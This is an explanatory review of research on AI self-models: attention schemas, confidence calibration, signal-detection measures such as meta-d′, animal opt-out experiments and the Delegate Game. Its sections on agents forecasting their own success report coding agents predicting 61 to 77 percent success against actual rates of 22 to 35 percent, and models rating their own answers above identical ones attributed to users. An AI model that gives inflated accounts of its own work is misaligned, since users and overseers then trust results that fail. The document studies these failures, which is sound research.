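The experiments described so far used small networks and simple tasks, and later work has only begun to extend them. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module to image and language transformers that compresses their attention scores into a limited set of codes and reconstructs the scores from them. Accuracy rose from 78.7 to 96.7 percent on one pair of tasks with simple shapes, but only from 83.44 to 83.46 percent on a set of eye-disease images. In one test with deliberately misleading images, the module made the network perform worse. The comparison networks lacked the module, so extra capacity or the filtering effect of compression could account for the gains.

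UCSB's *New PNAS paper using CNN emergent attention mechanisms* reports that a convolutional network, a common design for processing images, showed signs of attention even though Miguel Eckstein's laboratory had trained it only to detect a faint tilted line. Behavior that looks like attention is therefore poor evidence that a system has a module for directing attention, let alone a model of its own attention.

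Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, are more optimistic. They argue that attention schemas have consistently improved cooperation in artificial agents, although two of the four studies they cite for this tested agents that played alone. They also cite recent findings that large language models can monitor and adjust their attention during a task. But a model could adjust its attention in response to the input without representing the state of its attention, so these findings do not show that the models have attention schemas.

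### Useful and accurate self-models

A self-model is useful if the agent does worse without it, and accurate if it matches the facts about the agent. Most of these experiments measure only usefulness. Wilterson and Graziano supplied a schema that was always right. Liu and colleagues and Farrell and colleagues trained networks to predict their own attention, but report how well the networks did their tasks rather than how accurate the predictions were.

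Piefke and colleagues measured both how accurate their agent's self-model was and how much it helped performance. The agent's square indicated the spotlight's position only imperfectly, yet an agent with an exact copy did no better at tracking, scoring 3.73 compared with 3.74. When noise filled every pixel outside the spotlight, the square still contained information about attention, although the agent hardly needed it. An agent can therefore do well with a rough self-model, and even a fairly accurate one can make little difference to its performance.

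These studies found attention schemas only in systems built or trained to need them. The researchers gave the agent a schema, rewarded it for predicting its own attention, or provided a spare grid in a game where tracking attention helped. Whether schemas arise in ordinary networks, including large language models, remains unknown.

### What would count against the theory

An agent that steers its attention well without a schema would not refute the theory if it could read the position of its attention directly from the input. It would be stronger evidence against the theory if an agent still controlled its attention well when the input gave little indication of where its attention was and experimenters had scrambled all the information about attention in its activations.

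This test depends on a strict definition of a schema. Piefke and colleagues count any information about the state of attention in the spare grid as a schema. If a task is impossible without such information, every agent that succeeds must have it somewhere, and we learn little from finding it. A stronger prediction is that the agent has a distinct, simplified model of its attention and that errors in this model cause matching errors in control. For people, it would count against the theory if they could direct or suppress attention to an unseen stimulus as well as to a seen one when the signals are equally strong.

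The claim that an attention schema produces what people say about awareness needs a separate test, because a schema could help control attention without producing those reports. Thorat, who also worked on the 2024 ball-tracking study, makes this point with Chopra. They cite the philosophers David Chalmers and François Kammerer, who argue that a simplified model may explain why people describe awareness incompletely, but not why experience seems so hard to reduce to anything physical.

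None of the agents in these experiments could describe its awareness. Normandale and colleagues propose finding a candidate self-model in a system that can describe its awareness, changing that self-model, and checking whether both the system's priorities and its reports shift. To isolate the effect on reports, an experimenter would also have to hold attention itself fixed. If the reports then matched the actual state of attention rather than the altered schema, the theory would be wrong about where that system's reports come from.

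## Confidence ratings as a test of whether a model knows when it is right

Researchers can test a language model's self-knowledge by asking it a question with a known answer, having it rate its confidence in its response, and comparing that rating with whether the response was right. Psychologists have long used this two-step design with people. They call the initial judgment the type 1 task and the confidence rating the type 2 task.

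A model might read a sentence, decide whether its tone is positive or negative, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Some researchers instead ask for a percentage or offer a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and offers ten options, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Researchers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This number is not a self-report and can differ from the confidence the model states.

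### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model rates its answers at 80 percent, about 80 percent of them are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly and reports 90 percent confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't help a user find the wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, in which someone reports 100 percent confidence in every right answer and 99 percent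 in every wrong one. These ratings separate right from wrong perfectly, but anyone who takes the 99 percent literally will trust the wrong answers.

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other terms are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Cacioli's imaginary model has a calibration error of zero, so a low error is no evidence that a model can tell which of its answers are right.

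Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities language models assign to their answers were well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. The confidence that models state in words or numbers has been less well calibrated. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) reports that models mostly gave values between 80 and 100 percent, in multiples of five, whether or not they were right. People write about confidence in a similar way, so the models may have been imitating their training text.

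Newer models still have this problem on some tasks. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on recognizing a teenager's writing. Claude Fable 5's confidence correlated only weakly with whether it was right (r = 0.12), and three other models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 percent across the models, so a rating was a better indicator of which model gave it than of whether the answer was correct. This was a single unusual task, and models may do better on tasks they know more about.

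### Measuring sensitivity relative to performance

Sensitivity is harder to compare across models because it depends on how good they are at the task. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer makes decisions from noisy evidence.

Suppose a model must decide whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. In the theory, each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence for "written". Written sentences produce more on average, but the two kinds overlap. The model answers "written" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Its hit rate is the share of written sentences that it labels "written", and its false alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that it labels "written". Two quantities follow from these rates:

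d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence for written and for spoken sentences. The criterion c measures bias. It is zero when the model favors neither answer and positive when it needs extra evidence to say "written".

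Confidence ratings have a type 2 hit rate, which is the share of right answers that the model rates as high confidence, and a type 2 false alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers rated that way. Both rates depend on the cutoff for high confidence, so researchers try every cutoff, plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate, and measure the area under the curve. This type 2 ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for uninformative ratings and 1 for perfect ones.

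The ROC area tends to rise with d′, even if the model's ability to monitor itself stays the same. When a task is easy for a model, the evidence usually lies far from the criterion for right answers and close to it for errors. The model can then separate the two well just by giving lower confidence when the evidence is close to the criterion. When the task is hard, the evidence for many right answers is also close to the criterion, so this method works less well.

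Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings, where an ideal observer bases its ratings on all the evidence behind its answers. Software finds the value of meta-d′ that makes the observed ratings most probable. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. Liu and colleagues note that the ratio can also exceed 1 if the ratings draw on information that did not contribute to the answers.

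For example, suppose model A has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16. Its d′ is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2.0. If its meta-d′ is 1.2, its M-ratio is 0.6. Model B has a hit rate of 0.69 and a false alarm rate of 0.31, so its d′ is about 1.0. If its meta-d′ is also 1.0, its M-ratio is 1. Model A's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better, so they are more useful to someone deciding which answers to check, even though, unlike model B's, they don't use all the information available to the model.

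### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with every sentence in a new conversation.

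| Task | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | d′ | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| | M-ratio | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| | Type 2 ROC area | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | d′ | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| | M-ratio | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | Type 2 ROC area | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | d′ | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| | M-ratio | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
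| | Type 2 ROC area | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was clearly below 1, but all the models' ratings carried substantial information about their errors. GPT-5 reasoned before answering and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, which may explain part of the difference between them.

The ROC area and the M-ratio sometimes lead to different conclusions. GPT-5's area fell from 0.87 for tone to 0.73 for speech and writing, but its M-ratio hardly changed, so the area fell because the task was harder for it, not because its self-monitoring was much worse. DeepSeek's ratings of tone had a larger area than Mistral's ratings of speech and writing (0.80 compared with 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 compared with 0.77).

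Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models adjust their decisions to risk by telling them, in separate runs, that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In the speech and writing task, GPT-5's criterion moved from −0.13 to −1.21 when one answer was risky, and to 1.00 when the other was. It therefore required more evidence before giving the risky answer. The other models usually shifted in the same direction, but by less. Switching answers at random to avoid the risky one should have lowered d′, but d′ did not change significantly in 19 of 27 comparisons. This suggests the models mostly gave up the risky answer when the evidence for it was weak.

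### Limits of meta-d′

Meta-d′ assumes that the evidence is normally distributed and, in the standard version, that its spread is equal for both kinds of item. We can't observe this evidence directly in a model's answers, and if the assumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent work challenging the long-held view that the M-ratio is independent of d′ and of a general tendency to be confident. Comparisons are therefore safest between models with similar d′, as in the tone task.

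Meta-d′ is also limited to tasks that require a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli explains that open-ended questions such as "Who wrote this novel?" produce no hits or false alarms in the usual sense, because the model is not choosing between two kinds of item. Some researchers instead treat "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds and confidence as the evidence. But then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model's abilities.

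Cacioli instead divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

I is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, which measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. H is the entropy of correctness, which is highest when half the answers are right. The measure is zero if confidence is uninformative. It needs no assumption about normal curves and works for any type of question.

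Cacioli applied it to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study used 224,000 answers to factual questions and calculated confidence from token probabilities. On one set of questions, the values ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Gemma-2 was the most accurate model, but its confidence was the least informative.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that accuracy and informativeness ranked the four models in exactly opposite orders. Cacioli withdrew this result after finding that the automatic grader often marked right answers wrong when they were inside longer sentences. The grader had missed 53 percent of one model's right answers and 26 percent of another's. With better grading, the inverse relationship weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. Ground truth is easy to define in these tests, but errors in measuring it can look like differences in self-knowledge.

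### The choice of rating scale

The scale also affects the ratings. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings accounted for 78 to 92 percent of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68 percent of questions, but got only 79 percent of those right.

Every model had a higher M-ratio with a confidence scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models did not spread their ratings over that range, and the ratio fell for all of them. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, one model gave ratings well outside the permitted range 21 percent of the time.

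Dai and Wang calculated d′ from confidence and correctness, the practice Cacioli criticizes. Their M-ratios are therefore not comparable with those in the table and may not measure efficiency at all. The advantage of the shorter scale is more credible, because ratings on that scale also separated right answers from wrong ones better, while accuracy stayed stable. A low score may therefore partly reflect how a model tends to use numbers.

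### Training models to know what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. They counted a "yes" as high confidence and measured z(type 2 hit rate) minus z(type 2 false alarm rate).

They did not simply count how often the two replies agreed, because a model that answers most questions correctly can score well on that count by always saying "yes". Gemini 3 Flash answered 93 percent of the questions correctly and said "yes" to 96 percent, and its self-assessment was right 91 percent of the time. Always saying "yes" would have made it right 93 percent of the time. On the measure of separation, Gemini scored 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT 5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

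Park and colleagues then trained five small open models with an evolution strategy. Their software made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to the weights, tested each copy, and moved the original's weights toward those of the best copies. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another for a correct self-assessment. If only self-assessment had counted, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrong and always saying it did not know.

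All five models improved, reaching scores between 0.89 and 1.02. This measure is not corrected for task performance, and most of the models also became more accurate. But the smallest model's accuracy stayed at about 42 percent while its score rose from 0.20 to 0.93, so better answers cannot explain its improvement. The training also carried over to a format in which a model could reply "I don't know" instead of answering. In one model, the share of questions on which it answered correctly or appropriately said it didn't know rose from 60 to 78 percent.

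### Agents that forecast their own success

Kadavath and colleagues also had models estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to multi-step software tasks, where an agent forecasting its success has to predict how a whole sequence of its actions will turn out.

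The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems that require changes to several files. One agent worked on each task. Separate agents running on the same model estimated the probability of success before, during and after the work.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | ROC area before | ROC area after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
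| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. Forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after it, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing agent more confident. In one task, the forecast rose from 45 to 82 percent after the agent saw the proposed code, which then failed.

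Forecasts of success made during a task usually fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount whether the task would succeed or fail. Asking the reviewing agent to search for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered confidence equally in good and bad solutions, so it improved calibration without improving sensitivity.

The reviewing agent could not see the activations of the agent that wrote the code, so its forecast after the work tests its skill at reviewing code at least as much as its self-knowledge. The forecast before the work is a better test of a self-model, because the model has to estimate what it can do.

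In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models attempt tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection, and estimate their own chance of success after each action. Only four had significantly better sensitivity at the end than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine short programming contracts. A model earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could decline any contract. They chose the contracts so that the model could complete half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. But Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious in general without getting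 better at telling which contracts it could complete, which is a more limited kind of self-knowledge.

Newer models have replaced all of these. But Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which single-step tasks they could do, although the Claude models did improve.

Ratings can also depend on who an answer is attributed to. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were presented as the user's but as high as 60 percent when they were presented as the model's. This difference comes from a label in the conversation and does not help the model detect its errors.

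### Is confidence just a judgment of difficulty?

A model's confidence ratings could separate right answers from wrong ones simply because any observer can see which questions are hard. Good metacognitive sensitivity therefore does not establish privileged access. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes a model's own confidence from an item's difficulty for a whole population of models or people.

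People use such shortcuts too. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in the 1990s that people judge what they know by inferring it from cues, rather than by inspecting their memories directly. Some of these cues are public, such as how hard the question looks, and others are private, such as how quickly an answer comes to mind. Confidence based on private cues can still depend on the person's own state, so the objection applies mainly to confidence based on public cues.

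Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for privileged access by training models to predict whether they or another model would answer a question correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2 percent. But Llama got 78.3 percent of such questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as either model. The similar scores are therefore only weak evidence about whether Llama has private information about itself.

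A more informative result comes from a model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on the past successes and failures of eight models. It predicted whether answers from the much larger Gemma3-27B were correct better than Gemma's own stated confidence did, with an ROC area of 0.87 compared with 0.74. Gemma had not received this training, so it may still have private information that it did not use.

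If models do rely on apparent difficulty, they do not always judge it well. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of economics exam questions without solving them. The models recognized the very hardest questions, but otherwise their ratings had little relation to their own success in answering.

If confidence depends only on difficulty, then among equally difficult questions it should be unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this with simple images. In one task, the model had to say which of two patches had the higher contrast. The researchers made many images with the same difference in contrast but different random noise. They measured confidence as the gap between the network's scores for the two possible answers.

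Among images with the same difference in contrast, a larger gap strongly predicted a right answer. As the difference in contrast grew, the gap widened for right answers and narrowed for wrong ones, as signal detection theory predicts. When the evidence is strong, noise that causes an error usually pushes the internal evidence only just past the criterion, so the error comes with low confidence. If the model's confidence reflected only a judgment of difficulty, it would rise for both right and wrong answers as the task became easier.

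Kumaran and colleagues found the full pattern in four models, with one exception, and in a task where models recalled which of two cities was larger. In more complex scenes, confidence still predicted correctness beyond measurable features of the image, but it no longer fell for errors as the images became clearer. Random noise may also make some images harder for any viewer. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to compare the model's confidence with predictions by another model that saw the same images.

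This experiment measured the scores that produce the answer, not the model's stated confidence. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw's 2017 framework helps explain why this matters. In a first-order account of confidence, a person reads confidence directly from the evidence that drove the decision. In a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the decision using partly different information, so the person can realize that an answer was wrong just after giving it. An M-ratio of 1 does not show that a model has this second process, because the ideal observer in signal detection theory achieves the same ratio using only the evidence behind its decision.

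In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for such a separate process in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions and then chose a phrase to express its confidence. The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10 percent of the variation in the confidence ratings, while activations at the line break just after the answer explained 38 percent.

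To test whether these activations affect the ratings, the researchers replaced them with activations from another question. When the replacements came from a low-confidence answer, high ratings fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Replacements from other high-confidence answers had much less effect. The network computes these activations before it reads the request for a rating, because each position in the text receives information only from earlier positions. Changing the activations that produce the start of the answer had no effect on the ratings.

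These results favor a second-order process, but they do not necessarily show privileged access. Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, and another model could make the same evaluation by reading both. The extra processing also did not make the ratings more accurate than confidence calculated from the token probabilities (the ROC areas were 0.71 and 0.75, respectively).

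Park and colleagues tried to rule out the use of familiar cues by teaching a model facts about fictional events. After training on half of the questions and answers, the model could answer about half of the full set, but its score for knowing which ones was only 0.20. Self-assessment training on ordinary trivia raised the score to 0.65. The model could not have learned from its original training text which fictional questions it could answer. But it had seen some of them when it was taught the fictional facts, and it may have recognized those.

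Stated ratings can also underestimate what a network represents. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes items on which stated confidence separated right from wrong answers at close to chance, while probes trained on the network's activations did so with ROC areas of 0.6 to 0.8. The probes may have picked up question difficulty, so this does not prove that the network monitors its own knowledge. Still, poor ratings are weak evidence that the information is missing, which is one reason to use tests that do not require ratings.

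## Opt-out tests borrowed from animal research

Animals can't rate their confidence on a scale, so psychologists let them skip tests and check whether they skip the ones they would have failed. Researchers have recently begun to offer language models the same choice. A model's training text probably contains far fewer examples of such choices than of stated confidence, so imitating that text should help the model less on these tests.

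### A dolphin that could skip a trial

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such experiment in 1995. In a 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, the psychologist Robert Hampton describes how a dolphin learned to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 hertz and another after any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the trial with a very easy one. The dolphin seldom pressed this paddle after the lowest tones, but used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made the most mistakes.

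The dolphin may have skipped these trials because it registered its own uncertainty. Hampton lists three other explanations, and a different experiment can rule out each one.

| Explanation | How it would apply to the dolphin | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in the surroundings | Tones near 2,100 hertz have seldom brought a reward, so the dolphin learns to avoid them | Change the stimuli and see whether the animal immediately skips the new hard trials |
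| Cues in the animal's own behavior | The dolphin hesitates on hard trials and learns to press the third paddle after hesitating | Offer the choice before the test begins |
| Response competition | Neither main paddle attracts the dolphin strongly, so it presses the third by default | Offer the choice before or after the test, but not during it |

The first two explanations rely on public cues, which an observer could use as well as the dolphin could.

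### Declining a memory test in advance

Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, designed an experiment to rule out these explanations. A monkey saw an image on a screen and, after a delay, had to pick it out from a set of images. Hampton lengthened the delay until the monkey was often wrong but still did better than chance.

On two-thirds of trials, the monkey could choose whether to take the test at the end of the delay, before the test images appeared. On the rest, it had to take the test. According to Science News' *Unsure Minds*, a right answer earned a peanut and a wrong answer earned nothing. A monkey that declined the test got a food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

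The compulsory tests measure how well the monkey does when it cannot decline. Suppose a monkey remembers the image on 60 percent of trials and otherwise guesses among four images. It will get 70 percent of the compulsory tests right (60 percent from memory and 10 percent from lucky guesses). If it declines tests at random, it will get the same 70 percent right on the tests it chooses to take. If it declines whenever it has forgotten the image, it will get all of the tests it takes right.

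Hampton's two monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones. In further trials, they declined the great majority of tests when Hampton showed no image at the start, so that they had nothing to remember. They also declined more often after longer delays.

The timing of the choice matters because the monkeys chose before they saw the test, so they could not judge how hard it looked, hesitate over it, or decline because none of the images attracted them. They also saw new images every day, so they could not learn which ones to avoid. An observer who timed the delays could predict that a monkey would forget more after a long delay, but could not tell which of two equally long delays had ended with the monkey forgetting the image.

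A monkey might still use one public cue, noticing from its posture or general arousal that it was inattentive and declining the test for that reason. Hampton adds that this would explain the trials without an image only if we assume that seeing an image makes a monkey attentive. He tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely explanation.

In *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, six monkeys judged their memory accurately both before and during a memory test. Pigeons have not reliably passed similar tests.

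### Does an animal need to know that it is unsure?

Carruthers, whose theory holds that people learn their own beliefs by interpreting themselves, argued in 2008 that animals could pass these tests using only first-order states. He assumes that beliefs and desires vary in strength. Suppose a monkey must judge whether a box on a screen contains many dots or few. If the evidence is weak, it has only a weak belief that there are many, and therefore only a weak urge to give that answer. A moderate desire for the safe option can then be stronger than that urge, so the monkey can opt out when it is uncertain without representing its own uncertainty.

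Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, develop this into an account based on risk. In many of these experiments, a wrong answer leads to a boring pause before the next trial. They propose that on a hard trial the monkey anticipates this pause, finds the prospect unpleasant, and opts out to avoid it. People who take the same tests say they opted out because they felt unsure. But Carruthers and Williams point out that people are poor at identifying the causes of their choices, and may have come up with this explanation afterwards.

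When capuchin monkeys had to choose between two answers, so that guessing succeeded half the time, they made little good use of the option to skip. When a later experiment offered six answers and guessing succeeded less than 20 percent of the time, they began to skip hard trials. This suggests that the first experiment had measured their tolerance for risk rather than a lack of metacognition.

The second piece of evidence is a 2019 study in which Nicholson and colleagues gave people both an opt-out test and one that required stating their confidence. Scores on the two were almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as other adults on the opt-out test but worse on the confidence test. Carruthers and Williams infer that only stating confidence draws on the ability to reason about minds. They concede that the two tests could instead measure separate kinds of metacognition.

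Other researchers have defended the metacognitive interpretation, mostly against the simpler explanation that the animals learn by association. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argue in *Animal Metacognition* that associative learning explains some of the most important results poorly. In some experiments, for example, the animals received rewards and penalties only after a whole block of trials, which made it hard for them to link a particular stimulus with its outcome.

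Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review further evidence. If response competition explained the results, an animal should choose more hastily when the reward is more attractive, but apes and macaques that could check for hidden food before choosing did not. Researchers have also found that judgments about memory or perception can diverge from the memory or perception itself in monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own cognitive processes, while the evidence on capuchins remains unclear.

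These findings are strong evidence against an explanation based on simple association, but weaker evidence against Carruthers's explanation, since he already accepts that monkeys make flexible decisions. Impairing a brain region could disrupt how monkeys assess risk while leaving their memory intact. Subias and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an animal is merely uncertain or also knows that it is uncertain.

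Neural recordings help with part of this problem. Kepecs and colleagues (2008) trained rats to judge which of two odors in a mixture was stronger. The firing rates of many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating rewards, matched the predictions of mathematical models of confidence. Learned links between particular odors and rewards could not easily explain the pattern. The rats were also willing to wait longer for a delayed reward when their confidence should have been higher.

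*Metacognition in human decision-making* describes an experiment in which Kiani and colleagues recorded from neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys that were judging the direction of moving dots. On some trials, the monkeys could take a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. These neurons fire faster as evidence for a choice accumulates, and the researchers concluded that they also encode confidence. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision in the parietal cortex*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) found that shortly before a monkey reports its choice, such neurons carry information about whether the choice is correct.

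Animals therefore have internal signals of confidence and do not need to rely only on public cues. But some of these signals come from the same neurons that form the decision, as a first-order account would predict. Kepecs and colleagues proposed that the brain can calculate confidence with fairly simple operations.

### The Delegate Game

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the opt-out test for 17 language models released between February 2024 and August 2025. Each model first answered every question by itself in a baseline test. In the game that followed, it could answer a question or delegate it to a simulated teammate, and the goal was to get as many right answers as possible for the team. To show how good the teammate was, the prompt marked which of 50 earlier questions the teammate had answered correctly.

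Ackerman used 447 difficult science questions with multiple-choice answers and 500 factual questions with short answers. Converting each set to the other format gave four sets in total. The baseline test serves the same purpose as Hampton's compulsory trials, with the advantage that it covers every question the model later delegates.

The teammate is meant to discourage models from relying on how hard a question would seem to people in general. In a simpler version, where models could pass on a question and gained or lost a point for each answer, their decisions were more closely related to apparent difficulty.

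Ackerman also controlled for difficulty statistically. The controls included the subject and human experts' difficulty ratings for the science questions, and the topic and type of answer for the factual questions. Both analyses also controlled for the question's length and its share of non-letter characters. Where possible, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly.

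The main measure is a partial correlation, which shows how closely two quantities are related after accounting for others. With a single control, z, the formula is:

r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Here x could be whether the model was right at baseline, y whether it chose to answer in the game, and z how easy the question looks. Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.4, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with z. The partial correlation is then (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.2, so controlling for how easy the question looks halves the correlation between the model's choices and its knowledge.

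Many models had partial correlations significantly above zero, but the highest across all models and question sets was only about 0.3. Few models succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

This measure may underestimate a model's access to its own confidence. A model can be unsure and still guess correctly, or be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the probabilities that the model gave to the four possible answers at baseline:

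H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 2 bits when all four answers each have a probability of 25 percent, and about 0.24 bits when one has 97 percent and the others 1 percent each. After controlling for surface difficulty, the correlation between low entropy and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Ackerman could calculate entropy only for models that provide token probabilities, and only for multiple-choice questions.

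Delegation was also a better indicator of this internal uncertainty than stated confidence. When Ackerman asked the models to rate their confidence, the ratings were usually more strongly related to surface difficulty, and less strongly to entropy, than the decisions in the game were.

Response competition could still explain the results. In the original game, the model's next token could be either an answer or the symbol for delegating. If no answer had a high probability, the symbol could be chosen by default, like the dolphin's third paddle. Ackerman ran another version in which the model first output only its decision to answer or delegate, and saw the question again if it decided to answer. The models Ackerman selected for this test still generally succeeded, but the effect was smaller. This version removes direct competition between the answers and the delegation symbol, but the network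 might still compute possible answers internally and delegate when none is strong, much as Carruthers supposes monkeys do.

In the game, the models also made little use of whatever signal they had. A player that knows its own strengths and its teammate's should help the team do better than either player could alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

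### Models that are reluctant to delegate

Some models rarely delegated even when the record showed that the teammate had answered every question correctly. OpenAI's models were especially reluctant to delegate. Ackerman tested four of them on two question sets in two formats, and they showed a significant bias toward answering in all but one case. GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, delegated too much.

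Ackerman suggests that post-training gave the models these tendencies. Training an assistant to be helpful may also teach it to attempt whatever a user asks. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on Ackerman's experiments, reports the same general pattern without a teammate, so the reluctant models had not simply misjudged the teammate's ability.

This bias can hide self-knowledge. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right and delegates only two, both of which it would have got wrong. The correlation between its decisions and its baseline answers is only 0.14, even though it delegated no question it would have got right. A model with the same knowledge and no bias could delegate all 50 questions it would get wrong, for a correlation of 1. A low score in the Delegate Game is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks self-knowledge, especially if the model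 rarely delegates. The capuchins raise the same problem, because they began to skip hard trials only when the risk increased.

Developers have since replaced all the models that Ackerman tested, and the direction of the bias may have changed. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models tended to be underconfident after web-search tasks, whereas older models were overconfident. On some tasks, GPT-5.4 put its chance of success at 25 percent when it was actually about 75 percent. These were confidence ratings rather than decisions to opt out, but a model that is equally underconfident in the Delegate Game would delegate many questions it could answer, which would also lower its score.

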